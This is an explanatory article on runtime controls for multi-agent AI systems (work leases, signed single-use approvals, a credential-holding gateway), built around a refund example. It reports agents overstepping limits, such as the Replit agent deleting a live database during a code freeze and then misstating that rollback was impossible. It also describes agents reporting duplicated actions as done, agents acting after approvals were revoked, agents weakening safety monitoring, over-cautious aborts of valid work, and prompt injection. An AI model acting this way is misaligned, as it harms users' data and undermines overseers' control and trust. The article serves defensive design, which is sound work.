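# Runtime controls for multi-agent systems: work leases, single-use approvals and a single gateway for side effects

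## Agents, side effects and the three controls

A multi-agent system is software in which several AI agents work on related tasks, often at the same time and with no person following each step. An agent is a language model that an ordinary program runs in a loop. The program sends the model text, lets it call tools such as a database query or a payment request, and returns the results. Runtime controls are checks that other code applies while the system is working, unlike training, which shapes the model beforehand, and audits, which come afterwards. Three of these controls concern agents that change things outside their own workspace. A work lease lets the system take a task back from a stalled agent, a single-use approval allows one exact action to run once, and a gateway checks and records every change an agent makes in an outside system.

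### How a proposal becomes an action

A language model only produces output, and other software has to act on it. *How tool use works*, a page in Anthropic's documentation for developers who use its Claude models, describes this arrangement as a contract in which the model "never runs anything on its own." The developer lists the available operations and the inputs each one takes. The model returns a structured request, or tool call, that names an operation and supplies the inputs. The developer's code then runs the operation, except for a few tools, such as web search, that run on Anthropic's servers.

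The program calls the model in a loop. It first sends the user's message and the list of tools. If the reply contains tool calls, the program runs them, adds the results to the conversation and sends it all back to the model. The loop ends when a reply contains no tool calls, usually because the model has produced a final answer, but sometimes because it has reached a length limit or refused.

A tool call for a refund is therefore only a few lines of data at first: the name of the operation, an order number and an amount. No money moves until a program passes those lines to a service that pays refunds. Before that happens, ordinary code can inspect the request, hold it for a person to review, or discard it. Jin (2026), in *Agentao*, designs a system for running agents around this separation, in which the model proposes operations and the host program authorizes their execution. Jin offers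 no formal guarantee of safety, and the separation alone does not provide one, because somebody still has to write a correct check.

Many tool calls, such as looking up an order twice, do little harm if they go wrong. A side effect is a change outside the agent's workspace, such as a payment, an email or a deleted table. The target service is the outside system where that change happens. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) uses "sink" for the component that makes an effect durable and "commit boundary" for the last point at which the system can still withhold it. For a refund, that point comes when the payment service records the payment, and the shop can cancel the refund until then.

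Irreversible actions seem to make up a small part of what agents do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API. About 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, and 73% of the calls appeared to have a person involved in some way. These figures cover one provider in late 2025 and early 2026, and Anthropic could not always tell real financial trades from simulated ones. The irreversible share is small, but it amounts to about 8,000 actions in that sample. Human involvement also fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones. Anthropic suggests this may be because approving every step becomes impractical when there are many steps. Companies most want to use several agents at once on long, complicated jobs.

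### Handing out the work

A system with several agents needs a way to decide which agent works on what. An orchestrator is an ordinary program that assigns tasks to agents and tracks their state. In *Una especificación de código abierto para la orquestación de Codex*, Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock (2026) describe Symphony, an orchestrator their team at OpenAI built to run the company's coding agent, Codex. Before Symphony, most engineers there could comfortably manage three to five agent sessions at a time. With more, they forgot which session was doing what and spent time debugging long tasks that had stalled halfway.

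By default, Symphony reads the team's issue tracker every 30 seconds and runs up to ten agents at once, each in its own directory. It reserves each task before starting an agent on it, so that two agents do not get the same task. If an agent produces no events for five minutes, Symphony kills its process and schedules another attempt. Symphony does all of this by comparing timestamps and lists, without using a language model.

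However, the specification lets whoever installs Symphony choose the approval policy, and the agents themselves usually post comments and change the status of tickets. An orchestrator of this kind therefore firmly controls which agent is working on a task but has rather little control over what that agent does to other systems.

Gwen Davis, writing for the code-hosting company GitHub, finds that multi-agent systems behave much more like distributed systems than chat interfaces. Distributed systems are programs on separate machines that coordinate through messages, which may arrive late or not at all. In one of Davis's examples, an agent closes an issue that another agent has just opened. Davis recommends strict formats for the data agents exchange and a short, explicit list of permitted actions. Strict formats catch malformed requests, but not a well-formed request for a refund that another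 worker has already paid.

### A refund, and what can go wrong with it

In an invented example, an online shop's orchestrator holds the task "refund order 1182, $500", and an agent, Worker A, takes it. A staff member must approve the refund, and another company's payment service carries it out. If all goes well, Worker A looks up the order and proposes the refund, the staff member approves it, the payment service sends the customer $500, and the orchestrator marks the task as done.

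Worker A may stall while it holds the task. Its process may have crashed, or it may be waiting for a slow reply, and the orchestrator can't tell which. If the orchestrator waits, the customer doesn't get the refund. If it gives the task to a second agent, Worker B, and Worker A then wakes up, both may pay the refund. Longer tasks make this worse. Guanlan Dai, in *Agents Are Not Just a Model Problem. They Are an Execution Problem*, gives the example of an agent that crashes at step 13 of a database migration, two hours in, after emptying the old tables and redirecting live traffic. A replacement that started again from step 1 would be following a plan that no longer matches the state of the system.

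Agents can also take actions that nobody agreed to. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that William Baude of the University of Chicago asked Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes and went to lunch. He returned to a message from the agent saying it had accidentally deleted a year of notes and the current syllabus. Baude recovered the files from Dropbox. The same article mentions a Claude agent that deleted a company's entire database in nine seconds in April 2026. Nobody can step in that quickly, so the check has to come before the action. In the shop, the equivalent might be a refund of $5,000, or a refund to a stranger whose email contained text that the model treated as an instruction.

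An approved refund can still run twice. Suppose the payment service pays the $500, but its reply is lost on the network. Worker A sees a timeout, just as it would if the request had never arrived. Because it can't tell the two cases apart, trying again may bring the customer's total to $1,000, and giving up may leave the customer with nothing. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) describes a harder case, in which the original request is still on its way. Worker A can check the list of payments, find no refund, and send a new one, but still cause a duplicate when the original request arrives.

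The refund that runs can also differ from the one that was approved. For example, the staff member approves $500 on order 1182, but the payment service receives a request for order 1183. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories, all since fixed, from three agent products already in use. In 12, an approval did not cover the action that the product executed. In the other five, an approval stayed in force after the facts behind it had changed, for example after someone had rewritten the approved script. The advisories don't show how often harm occurs, but they do establish that shipped products make this mistake.

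Afterwards, the shop needs to know what happened, and Worker A's own account is weak evidence. Li ran agents through 25,930 test episodes on six simulated services, including billing and email, and graded each episode against a ledger of what the services had done. In 90% of the episodes where an agent duplicated an effect, it reported the task as completed. These reports were not necessarily deceptive, because in some tests the network delivered one request twice and the agent saw a single, ordinary confirmation.

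A confirmation from the target service can be incomplete as well. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an approved database update that succeeds but also leaves behind a notification that nobody approved. A log entry reading "update succeeded" would be accurate but would miss the notification. *Auditable Agents* (2026), a paper on making agents' conduct traceable, says the code that intercepts actions should keep a signed, timestamped record of the action, the policy decision and the outcome, even when the action is blocked.

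### What each control does for the refund

A work lease gives Worker A the refund task for a limited time. Worker A renews the lease by sending periodic signals called heartbeats. If these stop, the lease lapses and the orchestrator can give the task to Worker B. Each new lease carries a higher number, called a fencing token, so other components can recognize and refuse a late request from Worker A.

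An approval is a signed record that a named person permits one exact action, here a refund of $500 on order 1182. For minor actions, a policy service (a program that applies written rules) may sign instead. The approval includes a digest, a short cryptographic fingerprint of the request that no longer matches if anyone changes the order or the amount. It also includes a nonce, a value that the checking program accepts only once, so a copy of a used approval cannot authorize a second refund.

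Only the gateway holds the credentials for the payment service, and every side effect must pass through it. It checks Worker A's lease and approval, then forwards the refund with an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the payment service recognize repeated copies of a request and apply only one. It also writes a receipt recording what Worker A requested, who approved it and what the payment service reported. If the gateway cannot complete a required check, it fails closed, meaning it refuses the refund.

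The three controls draw on ideas decades older than language models. In *Leases* (1989), Gray and Cheriton gave a computer rights over its copy of a shared file for a short fixed term, ten seconds in their example, so that a crashed machine could delay the others only until the term ended. In *Using Encryption for Authentication in Large Networks of Computers* (1978), Needham and Schroeder used nonces, the idea behind single-use approvals, to stop an intruder from passing off a recorded message as new. The gateway comes from a principle that Saltzer and Schroeder named complete mediation in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975): "Every access to every object must be checked for authority."

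In Gray and Cheriton's design, the same file server granted the leases and controlled the writes, so it could delay a write until a lease had expired. With agents, the shop's orchestrator grants leases on tasks, but the money moves inside another company's payment service, which has no record of those leases. If Worker A can reach that service directly, its late refund goes through even if its lease has lapsed. If Worker A also has the payment password in its own memory, it can bypass an approval just as easily by sending the refund without asking anyone.

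## Why the rules are enforced outside the prompt

A system prompt is a block of standing instructions that an agent's program puts at the start of each conversation. The shop could easily add "pay no refund without an approval" to Worker A's system prompt, but that would only change which tool calls the model is likely to produce. If the program that receives those calls runs every well-formed one, it will also run a call that pays an unapproved refund.

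Anthropic makes the same distinction in the documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent: "Permission rules are enforced by Claude Code, not by the model." Prompt instructions influence what Claude attempts but don't change what Claude Code allows. For example, if a developer writes a rule against the shell command that deletes files, Claude Code will block matching calls from the model.

A check of this kind can be very small. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, write theirs as a function,

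g(tool name, arguments, database state) → {allow, reject},

which calls no model and changes no data. The shop's version might look up order 1182 and reject any refund larger than the customer's payment. Given the same inputs it returns the same answer, whatever the agent has read beforehand. But it covers only the rule that somebody wrote down, and only the calls that pass through it. It also has to be able to look up the facts that the rule mentions.

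A system prompt is also weak because it reaches the model in the same stream of text as everything else. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with a database, where a programmer can keep commands apart from data and so stop a customer's input from running as a command. A model receives commands and data as one sequence and predicts what comes next, so nothing guarantees that the shop's rules will take priority over a stranger's email. David C expects that training a model to favor some text over other text, or marking the email as data, will reduce the risk but not end it. The post therefore recommends "deterministic (non-LLM) safeguards" that limit what the system can do.

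None of this proves that models break written rules often enough to matter. If they did so only once in a million calls, many teams would be right to skip the extra code.

### A code freeze in capital letters

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from Replit, whose customers can create software by describing it. Fortune (2025) reports that a code freeze, which barred all changes to the live system, was in force and that the agent had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. It deleted the live database anyway, including records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

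SaaStr reports that the agent received eleven warnings in capital letters. The freeze existed only as text, so another warning would not have enforced it. At the time, Replit gave each app a single database for both development and live use. The agent had direct access to that database, so a destructive command from a development session ran against real business data. SaaStr adds that Replit's architecture made it impossible to enforce a true freeze.

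The agent later said that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, would not work. Lemkin recovered the data anyway, and The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback feature that covered database changes. SaaStr calls the false statement an attempt at concealment, but also notes that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, so it may have been a bad guess. The agent's explanation that it had "panicked" is poor evidence either way, because a model can generate a plausible account of its conduct without any record of the cause.

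Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced changes that mostly concerned access. The company separated development databases from live ones, improved its rollback system and began work on a mode in which the agent can discuss a project without changing it. Replit now documents that the database address in an agent's session points to the development copy and that the published app uses a different address. An agent that ignores a freeze in that session can still damage the test data.

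The nine-second deletion of April 2026 resembled this one. It happened at PocketOS, which supplies software to car-rental firms. According to TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, the agent tried to solve a problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, a hosting company, and afterwards quoted a rule from its own instructions against destructive git commands. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the founder blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. An access token with broad permissions let the agent reach the live system from a test environment, and Railway's interface erased the volume and its backups in one call, without requiring confirmation.

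Two incidents can't show how often agents ignore instructions, since nobody reports the freezes that held.

### How much a written rule achieves

Rules written in the prompt can prevent most violations. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 on requests designed to provoke violations of a company policy, such as a $500 limit on transfers. Without the policy in its prompt, the agent carried out a forbidden call in 98.5% of the episodes in the main test. With the policy, it did so in 14.8%, a reduction of about 85%. However, the agent also refused 8.8% of legitimate requests when it had the policy, and none when it did not.

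Every request in that half of the test was meant to provoke a violation, so the 14.8% is not a rate for ordinary work. It is still high for a rule that a program could enforce by comparing two numbers. Shang and colleagues then trained a second model as a guard, which let violations through in 8.2% of episodes. They recommend the guard for policies that nobody has turned into code, and note that developers can use a complete code check directly where one exists.

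The effect of the same prompt text also varies from model to model. In *SOCpilot*, Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 draft response plans for 200 real security incidents at a financial-sector organization. Adding the same policy text to both prompts sharply increased violations for the Claude model and slightly reduced them for GPT-5.2. A rule-checking program then removed 466 proposed actions that lacked a required approval, and the plans still covered as many of the human analysts' recorded actions as before. The evidence comes from one organization and mainly concerns two actions, isolating a computer and restoring one. Even so, a company that tests its prompt on one model can't assume it will get the same result on another.

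A model can break a written rule without leaving any sign of it. Reddy and colleagues used the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a test in which an agent serves customers under a written policy. Some of the test's tools will cancel a booking even when the policy forbids it, provided the request is in the right format. In 78% of the failures of GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, the final database was wrong although no tool had reported an error. Adding four checks in code raised the share of tasks it completed correctly from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a second set of runs gave almost the same gain. With GPT-5.2 the share rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but Reddy and colleagues did not repeat that experiment, and the margin of error on the gain extends almost to zero.

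*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) measured violations directly on the same airline tasks. With the policy only in the prompt, 66.3% of the data-changing calls made by a 26-billion-parameter open-weight model broke the policy. Checks in code reduced this to 2.6%. On retail tasks, the rate fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. The 66.3% figure depends on a strict reading of a rule about asking the customer to confirm, and a looser reading gives 36.8%. A small model is also more likely to fail to follow a policy than the best current models, so these results are better evidence that code checks reduce violations than of how large the reduction would be elsewhere.

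Better models may shrink all of these numbers, but they will help less when the model never receives the deciding fact. In one example from *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026), a user asks an agent to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. One file in it has a harmless name but contains pay guidance that only HR staff and managers may see. Wu and Gong built 60 risky cases like this and removed every sign of the restriction from what the tools returned. Five models each went ahead in 54 to 59 of the cases. These figures reflect missing information rather than disobedience. The company's own systems often hold the missing fact, and a check in code can look it up there.

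### When permission changes during the task

A fact can also be true when the agent reads it and false a minute later. Santos-Grueiro tested this with 18 synthetic tasks in which an agent reads some records, prepares a change and then writes it to a service. The system prompt included the rule that the agent may make a change only while its approval, and the conditions under which someone gave it, still hold. As soon as the agent's first preparation or write returned, the test program withdrew the approval or altered one of the conditions. Each task ran once for each of two such changes, for a total of 36 runs per model for each way of informing the agent.

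In the silent runs, the agent received no signal that its permission had changed. In the notice runs, a factual statement of the change came with the result of the preparation step. In the status runs, the agent could call a tool that reported the current state of its permission. The table shows how many runs the agent completed by making a change it was no longer allowed to make.

| Model | Silent | Notice | Status tool |
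|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Fable's totals are smaller because Anthropic's service refused many of its requests under a cybersecurity filter that also blocks harmless work. Fable's row covers only the runs that the service answered.

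In 22 of the 36 silent runs, the test program withdrew the approval or canceled the run or branch that the agent was working on, and the agent had no tool that could detect this. Any agent that finished the task in those runs was bound to break the rule, so the silent column is not a fair measure of disobedience. In the other 14 runs, an agent that looked again would have seen the change, such as a new version of a record or a required step that was no longer ready. Gemma still completed the task without authority in 13 of those 14 runs, Qwen in 11, Sonnet in 9 and GPT in 8. Fable did so in 6 of the 11 that its provider answered.

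The status tool helped only when the model used it. GPT called it after the change in 34 of 36 runs, while Sonnet called it in 12, Gemma in 6 and Qwen in none. Fable called it in 13 of its 27 answered runs. All five models had the same rule in their prompts, which gave them a reason to check.

Notices worked far better, but a notice can only help if it reaches the model before the model sends the write. In 12 of Qwen's 15 remaining cases, the model had sent the write together with the preparation request, before any notice could reach it. A more careful model would avoid that mistake, but permission can always lapse after the last message a model reads. The service that makes the change can still check permission at that point. Santos-Grueiro ran the same tasks against a service that rechecked authority as it wrote, a design called commit-time authorization, and the service let no unauthorized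 changes through. That result was certain in advance because the service and the scoring applied the same rule. The more useful result is that the service refused no writes in runs where permission had stayed valid.

Ordinary tests of agents can miss actions taken after an approval has been revoked. Santos-Grueiro took three customer-service tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, and added an approval that the test program could revoke. When the program revoked it just before the first write, GPT, Sonnet, Fable and Gemma each made the change in all three of their runs. The official scorer gave all 12 runs full credit, and did the same for the one revoked change that Qwen made. The agents had no chance to see the revocation, and the original test does not include such an approval, so the result reflects on the scoring, which compares the final database with the expected one. A company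 that chooses an agent by its score learns whether the agent issued the right refund, but not whether the refund was still approved.

### What instructions do well

The notice column strongly supports prompting. An accurate, timely notice cut unauthorized completions from 30 to none for Sonnet and from 25 to one for GPT. These models seem to follow an authorization rule when they are told that it applies. A system that promptly tells its agents when an approval is withdrawn will therefore have far fewer unauthorized requests to refuse.

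Explicit warnings can also make models too cautious. In a separate experiment, Santos-Grueiro showed the models whether a required fact had become invalid and let them only commit or abort each change. GPT committed 4 of 215 invalid changes, but it also aborted all 54 valid ones, asking for a further check that the experiment did not offer. Qwen committed 207 of the 215 invalid changes.

Instructions can also cover dangers for which nobody has written a rule. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. One job was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient, but the data made it impossible to do both. Teams tended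 to give up more safety than single agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about one point.

Much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in a team were less likely to test the finished program, and when they did see that it missed sick patients, they were less likely to try to fix it. Srinivasan and colleagues had the manager name one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file. This worked on three of the five models and unevenly on the other two. Combining the lead with a written safety specification from the manager worked most reliably. Group chat and mutual review did not reliably help. The successful measures were instructions, and the researchers tested them only on Claude models. On a second task, a news recommender,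 the combination only partly closed the gap for Claude Opus 4.6.

It is hard to see what check in code could have replaced the safety lead. A check that required both targets would have rejected every program the agents built. Requiring only the sepsis target would have stopped the dangerous programs, but someone would first have had to decide that this target mattered more, and the check would not have fixed anything.

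In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin concludes that "The harness and models matter, but the prompts matter more," where the harness is the program around the model. Lin's company, Cursor, makes a coding tool and ran hundreds of agents on a single project for weeks, including an attempt to build a web browser from scratch. The conclusion is a lesson from practice, offered without figures, about keeping agents coordinated and focused over a long job. If an agent writes bad code, another can usually redo it, but no agent can unsend a payment. Cursor's agents also mishandled the locks meant to stop two of them from taking the same task, so even coordination did not come from prompts alone.

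### Rules in code can be wrong too

Code enforces a bad rule as strictly as a good one. Yu and colleagues used a language model to turn written policies into checks, and one policy required authenticating the user before any action. The resulting rule blocked every tool until the user had logged in, including the two lookup tools that performed the login, so no conversation could proceed. Another rule required the customer's confirmation before eight read-only tools, so an agent would have needed permission to look up a flight. Of 79 candidate rules for the airline, 37% had structural defects of this sort, and only ten passed the full screening.

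A sound rule can also block legitimate work. In a banking test, Yu and colleagues allowed payments only to recipients whom the user had named or paid before. This stopped every payment to an attacker's account, but it also stopped an agent from paying a genuine bill, because the account number appeared only in the bill, where an attacker would put a false one. Completion of harmless tasks fell from 79% to 71%, although with 16 tasks that difference could be due to chance.

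The four airline checks of Reddy and colleagues also varied in accuracy. One fired 161 times and was right every time, while another was right only 5% of the times it fired. Their program let a call proceed if a check crashed, to avoid blocking good work. A gateway that fails closed blocks the call instead, so a bug in one of its checks can stop all the shop's refunds.

After a correct refusal, the outcome depends on the model again. For each model, Santos-Grueiro's protected runs included 42 in which the agent could still finish legitimately, for example by rereading a record and preparing the change again. GPT finished legitimately in 30 of these, Fable in 29, Gemma in 27, Sonnet in 16 and Qwen in 9. Fable's 13 failures were all runs that its provider had refused.

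This suggests a fairly clear division between the shop's prompt and its code. The prompt can cover how Worker A reads a complaint, what it looks up first, when it asks a person, and what it does after a refusal. It can also include aims that nobody can state exactly, such as treating customers fairly. The refund limit, the need for an approval and the match between the approved order and the paid one belong in code, because the shop can state them exactly and one miss costs money. Agents can also mistake loose wording in a prompt for a grant of authority. In October 2026, OpenAI described agents that had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring.

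Some rules can't work as prompt instructions. For example, Worker A couldn't follow the instruction "give up the task if you stall" because a stalled process can't act on its prompt.

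## Work leases and heartbeats

A lock gives one worker the sole right to something until that worker releases the lock. Programmers have long used locks to stop two programs from changing the same file at once. But a stalled process can't release its lock. If Worker A locks the refund on order 1182 and then crashes, nobody else can pay it until a person notices and clears the lock.

Agents can also handle locks badly while they are running. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin describes Cursor's first attempt to run many agents on one project. All agents had the same role and shared one coordination file. Each agent checked the file to see what the others were doing, locked it, claimed a task and updated its status. Agents held the lock too long or forgot to release it, and twenty of them slowed to the throughput of one to three because they spent most of their time waiting. More prompting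 didn't help. In an earlier account of the same test, Lin also reports that some agents tried to take a lock they already held, and others changed the file without taking the lock.

Part of the slowdown came from using one lock for the whole file, which made agents queue even when they wanted different tasks. Cursor then dropped the lock, let agents read the file freely, and rejected a write if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This reduced the waiting, but Lin reports that agents were still confused and that they chose small, safe changes over hard problems. Cursor eventually settled on planner agents that create tasks and workers that each complete one without talking to the others. None of this was a controlled comparison, and newer models may handle locks better, though an agent still can't release a lock after its process has died.

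### A lock that expires

A lease solves that problem by expiring. Gray and Cheriton concluded that with leases, crashes and lost messages would affect performance but not correctness, and that short leases would keep the performance loss small. Their conclusion does not cover machines that send false information.

For the shop, this means that a crashed worker delays a refund by a couple of minutes instead of blocking it. The orchestrator keeps one record per task and changes it through four operations:

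```
claim(task, worker)
    if task.status = "ready":
        task.status  = "leased"
        task.owner   = worker
        task.token   = task.token + 1
        task.expires = now + 120 s
        return task.token
    otherwise refuse

renew(task, worker, token)               every 30 s
    if worker and token match the task, and now < task.expires:
        task.expires = now + 120 s
    otherwise refuse

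reclaim()                                every 10 s
    for each leased task with task.expires <= now:
        task.status = "ready"
        task.owner  = none

release(task, worker, token, result)
    if worker and token match the task, and now < task.expires:
        task.status = "done" if finished, otherwise "ready"
        task.owner  = none
    otherwise refuse
```

The claim has to be atomic, meaning the database checks and changes the status in one indivisible step. Otherwise Worker A and Worker B could both read "ready" and start on the refund. Reclaiming has to be atomic too, or the job could take back a task that its worker had just renewed. Because each task has its own record, workers claiming different tasks don't have to wait for access to one file.

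The orchestrator renews a lease only if the worker still owns the task. Suppose Worker A's computer goes to sleep for five minutes and the orchestrator gives the refund to Worker B. When Worker A wakes up, it requests more time in its next heartbeat. If the orchestrator granted every such request, Worker A could keep treating the task as its own. The fencing token from the refund example also makes it possible to detect a worker that restarts under its old name and keeps using a lease from before the restart.

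The program around the model sends all these requests, so the model doesn't have to keep track of its leases. That program should also stop the agent if the orchestrator refuses a renewal or the lease runs out before a reply arrives. To do this, it needs to time the lease on its own clock, which can disagree with the orchestrator's. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (Metere, 2026) addresses this problem in a system that supervises agents and simulations on supercomputers. Each process times its lease from when it sent the heartbeat, rather than from when the reply arrived, and subtracts a safety margin, so it gives up the lease before the coordinators that granted it treat it as expired.

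### Choosing the times

With these settings, the orchestrator takes a crashed worker's task back 90 to 130 seconds after the crash. If Worker A crashes just after a heartbeat, its lease has the full 120 seconds left. If it crashes just before the next heartbeat is due, 90 seconds are left. The next scan may then come up to 10 seconds after the lease runs out. In general, with a heartbeat interval h, a lease length L and a scan interval s, the delay lies between L − h and L + s.

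A healthy worker can also lose its task if its heartbeats don't arrive. After a successful renewal, Worker A has three more chances to renew, at 30, 60 and 90 seconds. The heartbeat at 120 seconds comes too late. If the network loses 1% of heartbeats, and each loss is independent, all three fail with a probability of 0.01³, or one in a million. A hundred workers busy around the clock send 288,000 heartbeats a day, and any successful one could be followed by three losses, so one of the workers would wrongly lose a task about every three and a half days.

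The table shows the tradeoff for other lease lengths, with the same heartbeats and scans.

| Lease length | Time from crash to reclaim | Renewals that must all fail | Chance of this for a healthy worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 s | 30–70 s | 1 | 1 in 100 |
| 90 s | 60–100 s | 2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 120 s | 90–130 s | 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 300 s | 270–310 s | 9 | 1 in 10¹⁸ |

The last column is much too optimistic, because heartbeats tend to fail together. A network fault or database restart that blocks the heartbeat at 30 seconds often still blocks it at 60. Suppose the first loss still has a probability of 1%, but each loss makes the next one 50% likely. Three losses in a row then have a probability of 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5, or one in 400, which is 2,500 times as high as if the losses were independent. A longer lease still helps, but mainly if it outlasts the usual outage, so the shop should check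 how long its outages last before it chooses a lease length.

Problems can also affect many workers at once. If the orchestrator can't accept renewals for two minutes, every lease runs out at about the same time, even if every worker is fine. Agents on the same machine also compete for hardware. Lin found that when hundreds of agents compiled code at once, the disk slowed all of them down.

### What a heartbeat proves

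A heartbeat proves only that the code that sent it was running. The simplest kind comes from a background timer that runs beside the agent's main loop and sends a signal every 30 seconds. This is useful because it keeps the lease alive while the agent waits for a slow reply from the model, but it also keeps the lease alive if the main loop has frozen.

*Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, 2026), a version 0.1 draft from October 2026, proposes a common format in which agents report their state to a server. It recommends sending heartbeats from the agent's main loop. Each agent declares its heartbeat interval, and the server marks it as unreachable after 2.5 intervals of silence, which allows for one lost heartbeat and some network delay. For an agent that reports every 10 seconds, the limit is 25 seconds. If its main loop waits longer than that on a single call, the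 server will mark the agent as unreachable, unless the programmer finds a way to send heartbeats during the wait.

Marcus, a server that gives coding agents tasks from a shared board, doesn't use separate heartbeats. Marcus' *Resilience and Task Recovery System* explains that any tool call that reaches the server extends the agent's lease, even one that only logs a decision. A frozen loop stops making calls, so its lease is no longer extended. However, a working agent looks dead if its tools leave out the identifier the server uses to recognize the caller, or if it spends several minutes thinking or running a test on its own machine.

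An agent stuck in a loop easily passes this test. Worker A might look up order 1182 repeatedly and renew its lease each time. *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem from training a model to work in a computer terminal. A mismatch between two length settings made 98.3% of the attempts to summarize an agent's full history fail, so agents lost track of what they had done. They repeated finished work, and each repeated tool call would have renewed a lease. Their average number of turns rose from 22 to 30, and more of them ran out of time.

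Renewal can depend on progress instead. In the draft by Gosmar and colleagues, heartbeats can carry a counter that the agent increases whenever it completes a step. If the agent has a task under way and the counter does not change for longer than the agent's declared limit, the server marks the agent as stalled rather than unreachable, so an operator can tell a frozen agent from a lost connection. But a step can be any model call, tool call or message, so an agent stuck in a loop also increases the counter.

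The measure can catch a loop only if repetition can't increase it. For the refund, the orchestrator could record when the task reaches a new stage: order found, refund proposed, approval received, payment confirmed. For a programming task, it could count tests that pass for the first time. Marcus chooses lease lengths using a percentage that the agent reports about itself, which is easier to collect but depends on the agent judging its own work correctly.

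The table compares these signals in four situations. The call in the last column takes longer than the lease.

| What renews the lease | Process has crashed | Main loop is frozen | Agent repeats the same calls | One long call is still running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background timer | Lapses | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Any tool call | Lapses | Lapses | Stays | Lapses |
| Count of completed steps | Lapses | Lapses | Stays | Lapses |
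| New stage of the task | Lapses | Lapses | Lapses | Lapses |

The shop would want the lease to lapse in the first three situations and stay in force in the last. No single signal is enough for this, but the shop can combine two. A background timer with a 120-second lease detects crashes in about two minutes, and a separate, longer limit, say 15 minutes without a new stage, detects frozen and looping agents.

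None of this helps if anyone can send a heartbeat in Worker A's name. Metere's system signs each heartbeat with a hardware key and gives it a higher number than the last. An attack program that replayed 623 recorded heartbeats renewed no leases.

### Slow workers and dead ones

A system with a fixed time limit treats a worker as dead if it is busy for longer than the limit. Metere ran 16 agents on one model server with a single graphics processor, where a single request waited up to 670 seconds for a reply. By default, the agents' software stopped waiting for a reply after 120 seconds of silence. In one run, this limit aborted most of the agents' first turns, although the server was only busy. Metere raised the limit to 900 seconds.

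Work is often slowest at the start. Yang and colleagues trained their model on many machines, with steps that took about an hour each. The failures they observed were endless waits rather than crashes, and one unresponsive machine could hold up all the others. The time limits they inherited from smaller systems were too short for startup, when a machine has to compile code and fill its memory before its first step, so healthy machines were treated as dead. They now allow 600 seconds of grace at the start, then check every 30 seconds with a deadline of 120 seconds. They also set deadlines on short control messages but deliberately not on bulk data transfers, which can take several minutes even when nothing is wrong. These checks monitor training machines rather than agents, but an agent that has to download a large code base before its first tool call has the same problem.

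Marcus does the opposite at the start of a task. According to Marcus' *Assignment Lease System*, a new task gets a 60-second lease with 20 seconds of grace, so that the server quickly detects an agent that never started. After the first progress report, the lease grows to 90 seconds with 30 of grace, and between 25% and 75% of reported progress it is 120 seconds with 30 of grace. Above 75%, it shrinks to 60 seconds with 15 of grace. These times suit agents that start quickly and call tools often. They would not suit Metere's agents, some of which had to wait ten minutes for a reply.

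When a lease and its grace period have run out, Marcus takes the task away only if the agent has been silent for more than 1.5 times the median gap between its progress reports. An agent that usually reports every 20 seconds is allowed 30 seconds of silence, and one that reports every three minutes is allowed four and a half minutes. This is sensible as long as the work stays the same, but an agent that makes a series of quick edits and then starts a ten-minute test could lose its task during the test, because the quick edits have made its median gap short.

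The documentation gives an example in which an agent reports progress 40 seconds into its task and crashes at 55 seconds. Its lease and grace period run out at 160 seconds. The monitor detects this at 175 seconds, so the task is back on the board two minutes after the crash, and another agent has it at 180 seconds. Because the monitor runs only once a minute, it could have taken anywhere from 105 to 165 seconds to detect the same crash.

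Marcus sometimes takes a task from an agent that is still running. If that agent then reports progress and the server finds no lease on the task, the server creates a new lease and the agent carries on. If no other agent has claimed the task in the meantime, the harm is, as Marcus' documentation says, that the task briefly appears on the board as not started. But in the documentation's own example, another agent takes the task within five seconds. The renewal call shown in the documentation includes the task and the progress but not the agent's name. Unless another part of the program checks which agent sent the report, a late report from the old agent could extend the new agent's lease, and neither agent would learn about the other.

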